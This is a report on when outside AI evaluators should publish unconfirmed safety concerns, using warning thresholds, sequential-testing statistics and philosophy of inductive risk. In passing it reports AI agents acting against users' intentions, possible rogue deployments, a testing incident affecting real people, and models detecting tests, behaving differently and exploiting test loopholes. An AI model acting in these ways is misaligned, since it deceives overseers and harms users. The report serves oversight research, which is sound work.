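# When AI overseers should publish safety concerns before their evidence is conclusive

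## Who oversees AI systems, and what counts as inconclusive evidence

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and a small number of outside organisations now test many of the same systems. These outside organisations check whether a model will help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it will deceive its users, and whether the company's safeguards hold. They often find a sign of danger well before they can tell how common it is, what caused it or how much harm it could do. They must then choose whether to tell the public immediately or wait until they know more.

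In this report, an *overseer* is any outside evaluator, auditor or government institute that examines AI systems it did not build. The *developer* is the company that builds the system. A *signal* is an observation that suggests a hazard nobody has yet confirmed. Overseers differ a good deal in what developers let them see and whom they answer to, and both affect what they can say in public.

### Three overseers

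The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so it answers to ministers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of "frontier" systems, the most capable of their day. It added that the science was too young for its tests to certify any system as safe. AISI has more access than most overseers. The news site CyberScoop reported that when AISI tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its own safety-monitoring models.

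METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It says the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings" from organizations like itself. Donors, including AISI, fund its work. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally.

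METR has no client to please, but it does need the companies to give it access again. It acknowledged this, writing that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That rule is reasonable, but early warnings usually consist of claims that are not yet solidly defensible, so dependence on the companies' goodwill puts the most pressure on this kind of claim.

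Apollo Research is an example of a contracted assessor. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) states that the organisation generally asks clients to pay the market price, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. It also limits what it publishes when it thinks openness could do harm. Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, January 2026). It has outside investors and a second line of business in tools for monitoring AI agents. It therefore answers to clients through its contracts and to investors through its board, where it has reserved seats for directors who may put the mission first. It can see only what each client agrees to show it.

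The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, lists three functions for third-party assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), and warning the public is not among them. The three are confirming the developer's own tests, testing its safety claims by different methods, and adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

The word "auditor" slightly overstates what any of these bodies does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It concludes that auditing in this full sense does not yet exist. Most evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its responses, as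 any customer can. Developers grant deeper access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

### What makes a warning provisional

A *provisional warning* is a public statement of a safety concern, labeled as unfinished, that an overseer makes while still investigating the concern's truth, cause or extent. Overseers can respond to a signal in several other ways, and arguments about early disclosure tend to go wrong when people confuse these responses.

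Overseers can report a safety concern privately to the developer, the one party able to repair the system. This often works: Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. But nobody else learns of the problem unless the overseer or the developer publishes it. Overseers can also report in confidence to a government, which may be able to act without telling anyone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests a different level of detail for each audience. Developers may need the full account of a vulnerability to fix it. Trusted government bodies can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand the result but nothing that would help an attacker repeat it. Overseers can therefore publish a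 provisional warning while withholding much of the detail.

A leak differs from an overseer's warning. An employee who leaks discloses the company's information without its permission, often anonymously and often in fragments. An overseer issues a warning in its own name, can describe its method, and can be expected to follow up with a correction or a fuller account.

A warning is provisional if the inquiry behind it is still open, however confident or cautious its wording. Provisional warnings are easy to confuse with final findings because a final finding can also express a lot of doubt. For example, METR concluded that AI agents inside four companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The word "plausibly" expresses uncertainty, but the finding was final because METR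 had completed its planned assessment, which covered a stated period in early 2026, and stood by the conclusion.

### Five ways to be unsure

"Inconclusive" can refer to at least five different gaps in what an overseer knows.

An overseer may not know whether the behaviour occurred at all. Evaluators often have far too many outputs to read, so they use a second language model to sort them, for instance to count how often the first one refused a dangerous request. ISED warns that these automated judges can make systematic mistakes that skew the count in one direction, and recommends that people check a sample by hand. The records of a model's behaviour can also be false. According to a summary by the website noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined in its August 2026 investigation of an incident at OpenAI were spoofed.

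Evidence can also be inconclusive about how often a behaviour occurs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. That count shows that such incidents happen, but calculating a rate also requires the number of runs without one. Even then, a small sample leaves a wide range. In an example from ISED, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range in which one would expect the score to fall with other, similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. Safety tests are often much smaller. In May 2026 AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could break through "Cooling Tower", a simulated computer network that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts, a result quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude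 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Three successes show that the model can do it, but the same calculation as in ISED's example puts the success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. Halving such a range requires roughly four times as many attempts.

Suppose a model lies to a user during a test, and everyone agrees that it did. The cause may be how the developer trained it, the wording of one prompt, or a fault in the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that other people repeat important tests for this reason. It notes that repeat tests sometimes reveal errors in the original set-up, unrecognised biases in the scoring methods, or models that react surprisingly strongly to small changes of wording. If the test is at fault, the problem is the overseer's and poses little danger to anyone else.

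A result may also be real, frequent and well explained, and still not carry over from the test to ordinary use. AISI runs some of its cybersecurity tests with the developers' misuse filters switched off to find the most that a model can do, but customers get the model with the filters on. In July 2026, agents in one such test took action against real people and organisations. AISI had no doubt that this had happened, but its *Incident Report* (2026) left open how likely the same behaviour was in other settings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

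Finally, evidence can be inconclusive about the amount of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. There was little doubt that the models could produce expert-level laboratory instructions, but it was hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would still stop a person who had those instructions.

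The biological case shows how evidence can settle the first of these matters and leave the last wide open. The reverse can also happen. If a model gives out a working recipe for a nerve agent once in a great many requests, nobody will dispute the harm, but perhaps nobody will have measured the rate. An overseer that only calls its evidence "preliminary" therefore tells its readers very little, because it matters which question is still open. A warning can often be useful when the cause is unknown, since people can stop using a feature without knowing why it goes wrong. It is much less clear what they should do with a warning about something that may not have happened.

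### Why the gaps stay open

In most fields the obvious response to thin evidence is to collect more. AI overseers frequently can't, or can't in time.

Part of the reason is lack of time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, and that they often share a single, usage-capped connection to it with other testers. In *Early lessons*, AISI estimated that quick automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including time for staff to check and write up the results. Tests with some manual work by specialists took one to two weeks, and the deepest examinations, with full teams of experts and sometimes trials on human volunteers, could take several weeks. An overseer with a few days can run only the automated tests, and AISI advised against drawing strong claims from those alone.

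Short testing windows make rare faults especially easy to miss. If a fault appears on average once in every 1,000 runs, a tester who has time for only 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Even with 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it is about 37%. A product that people use a million times a day would show the fault about 1,000 times daily.

Developers also keep changing their systems, sometimes because of the tests. A fix before release helps users, but the overseer's finding then applies to a version that no customer will get, and the overseer may have no chance to check the new one. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to retest them, and they warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Changes can also make things worse. The version of Mythos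 that beat Cooling Tower appeared a month after the model's initial launch, so an overseer who had relied on the earlier tests would have understated what the model could do.

The third difficulty, "evaluation awareness", is the most awkward because waiting does not resolve it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes it as a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its responses. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has models exploiting loopholes in the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, or worse if it treats the scenario as fiction in which nobody can get hurt. Either way, running the test 10,000 times instead of 100 only measures more precisely how the model behaves in tests. Apollo's answer is "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine what goes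 on inside the model as well as what comes out of it, but few overseers have that access.

### Acting and speaking

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce measures that do nothing or do harm, and may be stuck with them. But "waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks".

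An overseer with an unconfirmed signal faces a similar tension to a government considering regulation, but it is deciding whether to speak rather than whether to act. A government's rules bind developers and may be slow to undo, whereas an overseer's warning binds nobody, and the overseer can revise it a week later. A warning can still harm the developer's reputation and the overseer's credibility if the concern comes to nothing, but these harms differ from those of a bad law. Someone could therefore consistently want strong evidence before a government regulates and accept much weaker evidence before an overseer says what it has seen.

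Governments need early evidence to handle their dilemma well, but an overseer can give it to them in confidence, just as it can tell the developer privately. The case for a *public* warning therefore depends on what everyone else could do with it. Customers might switch off a feature, companies might check their own systems for the same fault, and researchers might repeat the test and find that the first result was a mistake.

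## The argument for warning early and the probability it needs

An overseer that issues a provisional warning relies on five claims, whether or not it spells them out:

1. The hazard is probable enough, on the evidence so far, to be worth a warning.
2. Somebody outside the developer can do something useful with the warning.
3. Harm will occur while the overseer waits for better evidence.
4. If the warning is wrong, the overseer can correct it at a bearable cost.
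5. No less public channel, such as a private report to the developer, would do as well.

If all five hold, the overseer should speak. An invented case helps show when they do. Suppose an overseer is testing an AI agent that handles email and files for office workers, and suspects that under some conditions it sends confidential files to outside addresses. Of similar agents examined before, 5% had this fault. The overseer's test, which catches 80% of the agents that have the fault and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't, flags this one.

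### How each claim can fail

Even when a test this good flags an agent, the agent probably doesn't have the fault. Out of 1,000 such agents, 50 have the fault, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that don't have it. Only 40 of the 135 flagged agents are faulty, so the probability that this one is faulty is about 30%.

That calculation needs the 5%, and a new kind of agent may have no track record to estimate it from. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, noted that the leading statisticians of his day thought it often impossible to justify any such starting figure. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed a rule that doesn't need one, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule works poorly for warnings because a *missed warning* (silence, or a warning given too late, about a real hazard)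 is usually worse than a *false alarm* (a warning about a hazard that did not exist). An overseer following it would therefore publish every suspicion, however faint. Jeffrey objected that people who use the rule treat nature as an opponent out to hurt them. A rough starting figure with its basis stated seems better than Wald's rule.

A warning may also be most useful to people who want to exploit the fault. An office manager who hears about the leaking files can lock the confidential folders, but a thief can start looking for the trigger. The overseer can keep the trigger secret, but then customers can't check whether their own set-up is exposed. For some faults, the only useful response is a repair that only the developer can make, so a public warning does little except put pressure on the developer.

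When an overseer tests a model before its release, it can often wait for a better result with almost no harm to the public, because the model has no customers yet, provided the developer waits too. The third claim is about how fast harm accumulates, and even a frightening fault may do very little harm in a month if few people use the product.

Later research can't always be relied on to correct an early conclusion, because the conclusion can discourage that research. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017) give a medical example in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. Four trials had suggested that cooling comatose patients after a cardiac arrest reduced deaths by 17%. International guidelines recommended cooling for ten years, during which nobody ran another randomised trial comparing it with no temperature control in these patients. When a new trial compared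 33°C with 36°C, the apparent benefit disappeared, and Wetterslev and colleagues judge the original result a false positive. An AI overseer can guard against this by announcing its follow-up tests along with its warning. But it needs the developer's cooperation to run them, and a developer embarrassed by the warning may not cooperate.

The fifth claim is the most open to challenge, because a private report reaches the people who can fix the fault without alarming anyone else, and the overseer can set a deadline after which it will publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviews by outside evaluators inside AI companies, assumes that the developer sees the full findings first. It also describes the risks of keeping the findings private. If nobody outside the company learns of an assessment, the developer faces no public pressure to deal with serious concerns. Announcing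 only that an assessment took place could be worse, since people may take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate.

### The warning threshold

How probable is "probable enough"? Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real. Let *B* be the net benefit of warning about a real hazard, which is the harm that the warning prevents minus any harm it does even when correct. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm: customers who drop a sound product, staff who spend a week checking for nothing, readers who pay less attention next time. Compared with staying silent, an overseer that warns gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Warning is better than silence when

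pB − (1 − p)C > 0, which means p > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the *warning threshold*. If preventing the leaks is worth nine times as much as avoiding a false alarm (B = 9C), the threshold is 10%. The probability in the invented case is 30%, so the overseer should warn, even though about seven in ten warnings based on evidence like this would be false alarms.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version of the formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone healthy and takes the place of C. The paper also reports that doctors have made little use of the formula because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones at which they act.

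One of their explanations is that the formula assumes the probability and the benefit are independent. If a doctor defines the disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot, the calculation counts that event twice. An overseer could easily make the same mistake. If it defines the hazard as "customers will lose files", then p already includes the chance that the fault does any damage, and discounting B for that chance would count it twice. It is cleaner to define the hazard as the fault itself and put everything about damage into B. Under that definition, a warning about a real fault is not a false alarm, even if the fault hurts nobody.

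### When to wait

The overseer also has a third option, which is to test again before it says anything. Suppose for now that waiting would settle the question completely, and that a share *L* of the avertable harm would occur in the meantime. An overseer that waits never raises a false alarm, and it gains (1 − L)B if the hazard is real. Waiting is better than warning immediately when

p(1 − L)B > pB − (1 − p)C, which means L < (1 − p)C/(pB).

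In the invented case, the right-hand side is about 0.26. If the agent would leak files at a steady rate for twelve weeks, until a new version replaced it, the overseer should wait for an answer that takes three weeks but not for one that takes four.

Real retests seldom settle the question. Suppose the overseer can only repeat a test as good as the first, with independent errors. A second flag would raise the probability to 77%, and a clean result would lower it to just under 9%. The retest could change the decision, because 9% is below the threshold, but it would also miss a fifth of the faulty agents. An overseer that warns only after a second flag gains 0.8p(1 − L)B and loses 0.1(1 − p)C. This is better than warning at once only if L is below about 5%, which is four days out of twelve weeks. If the second test shares the first one's defect, such as a badly worded prompt, it provides no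 new information and isn't worth any delay.

Pauker and Kassirer described the general pattern for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), using two probability thresholds. Below the lower one a doctor should withhold treatment, above the higher one the doctor should treat without further tests, and in between the doctor should test. For the leaking agent, if a retest would let a fifth of the avertable harm happen, the two thresholds are about 2% and 22%. The overseer should therefore test again if its suspicion is at 15%, but warn now about the 30% signal. It can keep testing after it warns.

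### Which numbers change the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were. The last column uses the generous assumption that waiting would settle the question.

| Assumption | Probability of a real fault | Warning threshold | Warn now if waiting would lose more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 30% | 10% | 26% of avertable harm |
| 1% of similar agents have the fault, instead of 5% | 7% | 10% | Don't warn yet |
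| The test wrongly flags 30% of sound agents | 12% | 10% | 79% |
| B is 19 times C | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| B is twice C | 30% | 33% | Don't warn yet |
| A private report would prevent 80% of the harm anyway | 30% | 36% | Don't warn yet |

The last row shows why the fifth claim matters. The formula compares warning with silence, but an overseer that can tell the developer privately should count in B only the harm that a public warning would prevent beyond what the private report would. If the private report would lead the developer to fix most of the problem, B shrinks from 9C to 1.8C and a 30% probability is no longer enough. At that probability, a public warning stops being justified once the private report would prevent about three-quarters of the harm.

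An overseer can measure some of these numbers. It can plant the fault in test agents to see how often its test catches the fault, and run the test on agents known to be sound to count the false flags. The share of similar agents with the fault is harder to measure, but doubling the estimate gives a probability of 47% and halving it gives 17%. Both are above the threshold, so an error of that size would not change the decision.

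B, C and L are harder to estimate. B depends on what readers will do with the warning, and on how many people use the product and for what, which the developer knows but may not disclose. C is partly harm to the developer, which has every reason to exaggerate it, and partly damage to the overseer's future credibility. L depends on how quickly the developer will act, which the overseer must predict. The exercise is still useful because the decision only needs rough ratios. With a 30% probability, the overseer has to judge whether B is more than about 2.4 times C, and people can often do that without knowing either figure.

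### What one observation can prove

Sometimes an overseer has seen the system do the dangerous thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a single success conclusively shows that a system has an ability, which sets a lower bound on what it can do. A failure shows much less, because testers may not have found the right method. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, exploited only 5% of the software flaws in a certain class. When other testers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

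If the leaking agent sends out a file once and the record is genuine, p for the claim "this agent can leak files" is close to 100%. How often it leaks remains as uncertain as the frequency in AISI's Cooling Tower test, because one leak in 100 runs fits a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%. This range also assumes that the test runs resemble what customers do, but testers looking for a failure deliberately choose unusual conditions.

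The uncertainty is now in B rather than p, because the overseer knows that the fault exists but not how much harm a warning would prevent. The threshold is always below 100% when B is positive, so a proven fault is worth a warning even if it is fairly rare. If the fault is so rare or trivial that a true warning would do more harm than good, B is negative and no amount of certainty justifies the warning. The overseer must not let near-certainty that the agent can do something become a claim about how often that happens. The overseer has good evidence for writing "the agent leaked a file in one of our 100 tests," but shortening that to "the agent leaks files" will mislead most readers.

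### Looking more than once

Overseers usually check test results as they arrive over days or weeks. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a new model misbehaves more often than the old one. It checks the running totals every Friday and plans to publish as soon as the difference is "significant at the 5% level", which means that a gap this large would appear by chance only 5% of the time if the models misbehaved equally often. If it checks five times, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

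This happens because a chance difference can cross the line at any look, and the overseer stops at the first look where one does. The rate is lower than the 23% for five separate experiments because each Friday's total includes the data from earlier Fridays, so the results tend to agree. Wetterslev and colleagues give 8% for two looks, 25% for twenty and 37% for a hundred. Stuart Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives 53% for a thousand looks, and the figure approaches 100% as the looks continue, even when the two things being compared are identical.

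For the agent with the suspected leak, a flag from a test that caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 5% of sound agents would make the fault 46% probable. If five unplanned looks at the data had raised the false-flag rate to 14% and left the catch rate unchanged, the true probability would be 23%, half of what the overseer believed.

Clinical trials correct for this with stricter limits at the early looks. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three well-known sets of limits for a trial with five evenly spaced looks. Pocock's limit is a significance level of about 1.6% at every look. Peto's is 0.1% at the first four looks and 5% at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming limits are extremely strict at first and relax to about 4% by the end, on the reasoning that early results are the least stable. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue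 recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that with ten looks, a limit of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

These limits require a fixed number of looks, which an overseer may be unable to promise if its access depends on a developer. A later method, alpha-spending, is more suitable. The researchers decide in advance how much of their 5% they may use by the time they have a given fraction of the data, and can then look when they get the chance. A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke used this method. It stopped at its first planned look, with data from 174 of the 690 planned patients, because the result was well beyond the strict limit for that stage. The estimated benefit barely changed when the final analysis added the other patients who had already enrolled.

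AI overseers should borrow only some of this strictness, because the strict rules mainly prevent researchers from announcing too early that a treatment works. The draft guideline on adaptive trials (2025) from the ICH, an international body that sets common standards for drug trials, says that stopping early for benefit typically takes "highly persuasive results". Trials treat signs of harm differently. A serious, unexpected injury may go to the trial's monitoring board immediately, and the board weighs it against the benefits seen so far. Ciolino and colleagues describe an Alzheimer's drug trial that ended because of signs of liver damage after 557 of a planned 1,650 participants had joined. In AI safety testing, the claim that a system is safe is the counterpart of the claim that a treatment works, and it most needs O'Brien–Fleming strictness.

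Trials also offer a reason for caution about publicity. Monitoring boards keep early results secret because participants and doctors who hear them may change their behaviour and spoil the trial. The boards can still protect participants by recommending that the trial stop. An overseer examining someone else's product usually has no such way to protect its users, so it has more need to publish its concerns.

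An overseer that publishes as soon as a rate looks alarming should expect later estimates of that rate to be lower. The ICH warns that ordinary estimates from trials that stop early can be biased, and recommends methods that adjust for this. If a rate looked bad enough to publish in week two, chance probably raised it partly. If the overseer says this when it publishes, a lower rate in week six is less likely to look like a retreat from the warning.

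### Who decides what counts as enough

The warning threshold depends on B and C, and setting their values requires judgements about what matters. Some scientists would say that making such judgements is not their job. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether it is, and the argument bears directly on what an overseer should publish.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should require much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

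Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from much the same examples. Suppose a scientist has to accept or reject the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet vaccinating pet monkeys but not for a doctor vaccinating children, so a single answer will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but report the probability and let each user decide.

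This is attractive for AI warnings because the stakes differ between users of an AI agent at least as much as they do between children and monkeys. A hospital might think a leak of patient records is 19 times as bad as going without the agent for a fortnight, so it should switch the agent off if the probability of a leak is above 5%. A student who uses the agent to file lecture notes might think a leak is about as bad as going without it, which puts the threshold at 50%. If the overseer reports a probability of 30%, the hospital should switch the agent off and the student should keep using it. If the overseer reports only "unsafe" or "no confirmed problem", one of them is likely to make the wrong choice.

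Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 30%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 30%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and admitted that the difficulties might be fatal to it. In practice the problem seems milder, because an overseer can report a range of 17% to 47%, and the hospital and the student will each make the same choice anywhere in that range.

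Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), raised an objection that is harder to answer. Scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report, and the people who read the final figure never see those choices. In her example, research on the toxic pollutant dioxin, pathologists had to decide which borderline growths on slides of rat liver to count as cancers, and three evaluations of the same slides produced different results. Scientists also had to choose whether to assume that dioxin has a safe dose. Countries that assumed it does permitted about 100 times as much dioxin as countries that didn't.

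AI overseers make similar choices when they decide which borderline transcripts count as a leak. Suppose the overseer counts doubtful cases too, and its test now catches 95% of faulty agents but also flags 40% of sound ones. The probability that a flagged agent is faulty drops from 30% to 11%. The overseer could honestly report either figure, and the hospital could use either to weigh the consequences of acting or waiting, but it can't correct for a decision about doubtful transcripts that nobody told it about. Jeffrey's approach can partly address this if the overseer publishes its scoring rules and raw counts, but not fully when the transcripts themselves are too sensitive to release.

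Douglas also argues that because people treat what scientists say as authoritative, scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results if they are wrong. This applies especially to a government institute such as AISI. Suppose it rarely comments on individual products, then publishes a page saying only that an agent has a 30% chance of leaking files. Many customers will hear that the government has warned about the agent but never see the number. Jeffrey's division of labour fails here, because the institute made a decision on everyone's behalf when it chose to publish.

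If people believe the institute publishes whenever its test flags an agent, they will take silence as a clean result and lower their estimate of the probability of a fault from 5% to about 1%. That would falsely reassure them if the institute was silent because it had run out of time or because the developer had asked it to wait.

Jeffrey's advice would work much better if publication were routine. An institute that released its figures for every system it tested, on a fixed timetable, would no longer be singling anyone out, and readers might learn to look at the numbers. An institute that publishes only occasionally is making the kind of judgement Rudner described. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs which no formal method can settle, and the choice of B and C is one of them. But the institute can state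 its choice, and Rudner thought that objectivity consists at least partly in being precise about one's value judgements. If the institute publishes its 30%, its 10% threshold and the nine-to-one ratio behind it, a developer who thinks the ratio should be two to one can show that the warning was premature, and a hospital that thinks it should be nineteen to one can see that the institute should have warned at 5%.

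## How false alarms and stated uncertainty affect trust

If an overseer publishes a concern that proves wrong, fewer people may listen to its next one. This loss of trust is part of C, the harm done by a false alarm, and nobody has measured it for AI overseers. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent enough to yield statistics, and from old disputes over chemicals, food and medicines.

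### What counts as a false alarm

Suppose an overseer warns that an office agent may leak files, and a year later no customer's files have leaked. The agent may never have had the fault. If it did, the warning may have led customers to lock their confidential folders, or everyone may have ignored it and been lucky. The warning was a false alarm only if the fault never existed, but outsiders can't tell which of these happened. A warning that prevented a leak therefore looks like a mistake unless someone examines the agent afterwards and publishes the result.

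Small risks cause similar confusion. If an overseer correctly gives a 10% chance that thieves will exploit a fault this year, nine times out of ten they won't. One year without an exploit is therefore almost no evidence of whether the 10% was right.

People disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked Americans who had recently been under a tornado warning what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as forecast. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, because of a mistaken report or even a lie. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. Because about a third of these people take "false alarm" to imply that someone was at fault, an overseer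 whose warning turns out to be wrong has good reason to explain why it was reasonable at the time.

### The biology precautions of 2025

One hard case arose in 2025, when developers added extra safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that bears directly on that fear. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the ordinary internet and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that researchers use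 to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The trial doesn't show that the developers had raised a false alarm. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that the models doubled a novice's odds should still have put it at about 40% after hearing only that the trial had found "no significant difference".

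The secondary results, by contrast, mostly favored the AI group. In that group 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62.

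The trial counts against the more dramatic fears about these models, because an effect much larger than 2.6 times now looks unlikely for novices like these. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, people who used them more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer's announcement that its model *would* let novices make viruses would now look overstated. "We cannot rule it out" was accurate in 2025, and it is still accurate after the trial for a moderate amount of help.

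The trial also did not test the safeguards, because the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) on the participants' models were switched off. It left out some steps a real attacker would have to complete, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and gave participants less time than a determined attacker might take.

The study is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The models' errors held people back in assembling DNA, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer such errors. They also expect novices to become better at getting help from the models. For these reasons, they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Someone who used the result in late 2026 to dismiss a warning about a current model would be relying on evidence about a much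 weaker one.

### Do people stop listening?

False alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings, an idea often called the "cry wolf" effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published the best-known account of it in 1984. In his laboratory experiments, volunteers who were threatened with an electric shock that was then cancelled showed less fear when he threatened them again. But fear only roughly predicts action, since someone can feel calmer about a tornado siren and still go down to the cellar.

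*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured decisions instead. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer aid. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes a version of this experiment in which salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. In the warning formula, B is therefore $4,000 and C is $1,000, so the right threshold for salting is a 20% chance of freezing. Some participants had an aid that used this threshold, while others had one that advised salting too readily or too rarely. The table covers 60 nights, and its last two columns are calculated from LeClerc's counts.

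| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed, out of 18 | Cost of always obeying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Even the best possible aid was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time when it advised salting. Doubling its threshold reduced that share by only 11 percentage points and made it miss 11 of the 18 freezes instead of two. An overseer that raises its threshold to protect its reputation could likewise make its warnings only slightly more reliable while missing many more real problems.

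The published experiment had 354 participants and found a significant, moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Telling people the probability of a freeze helped more than slightly reducing the number of false alarms, which made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study casualties from 1986 onwards. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other factors such as storm strength and warning time. Trainor and colleagues cite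 earlier work in which the same two economists estimated the increase in casualties at 29% to 40%.

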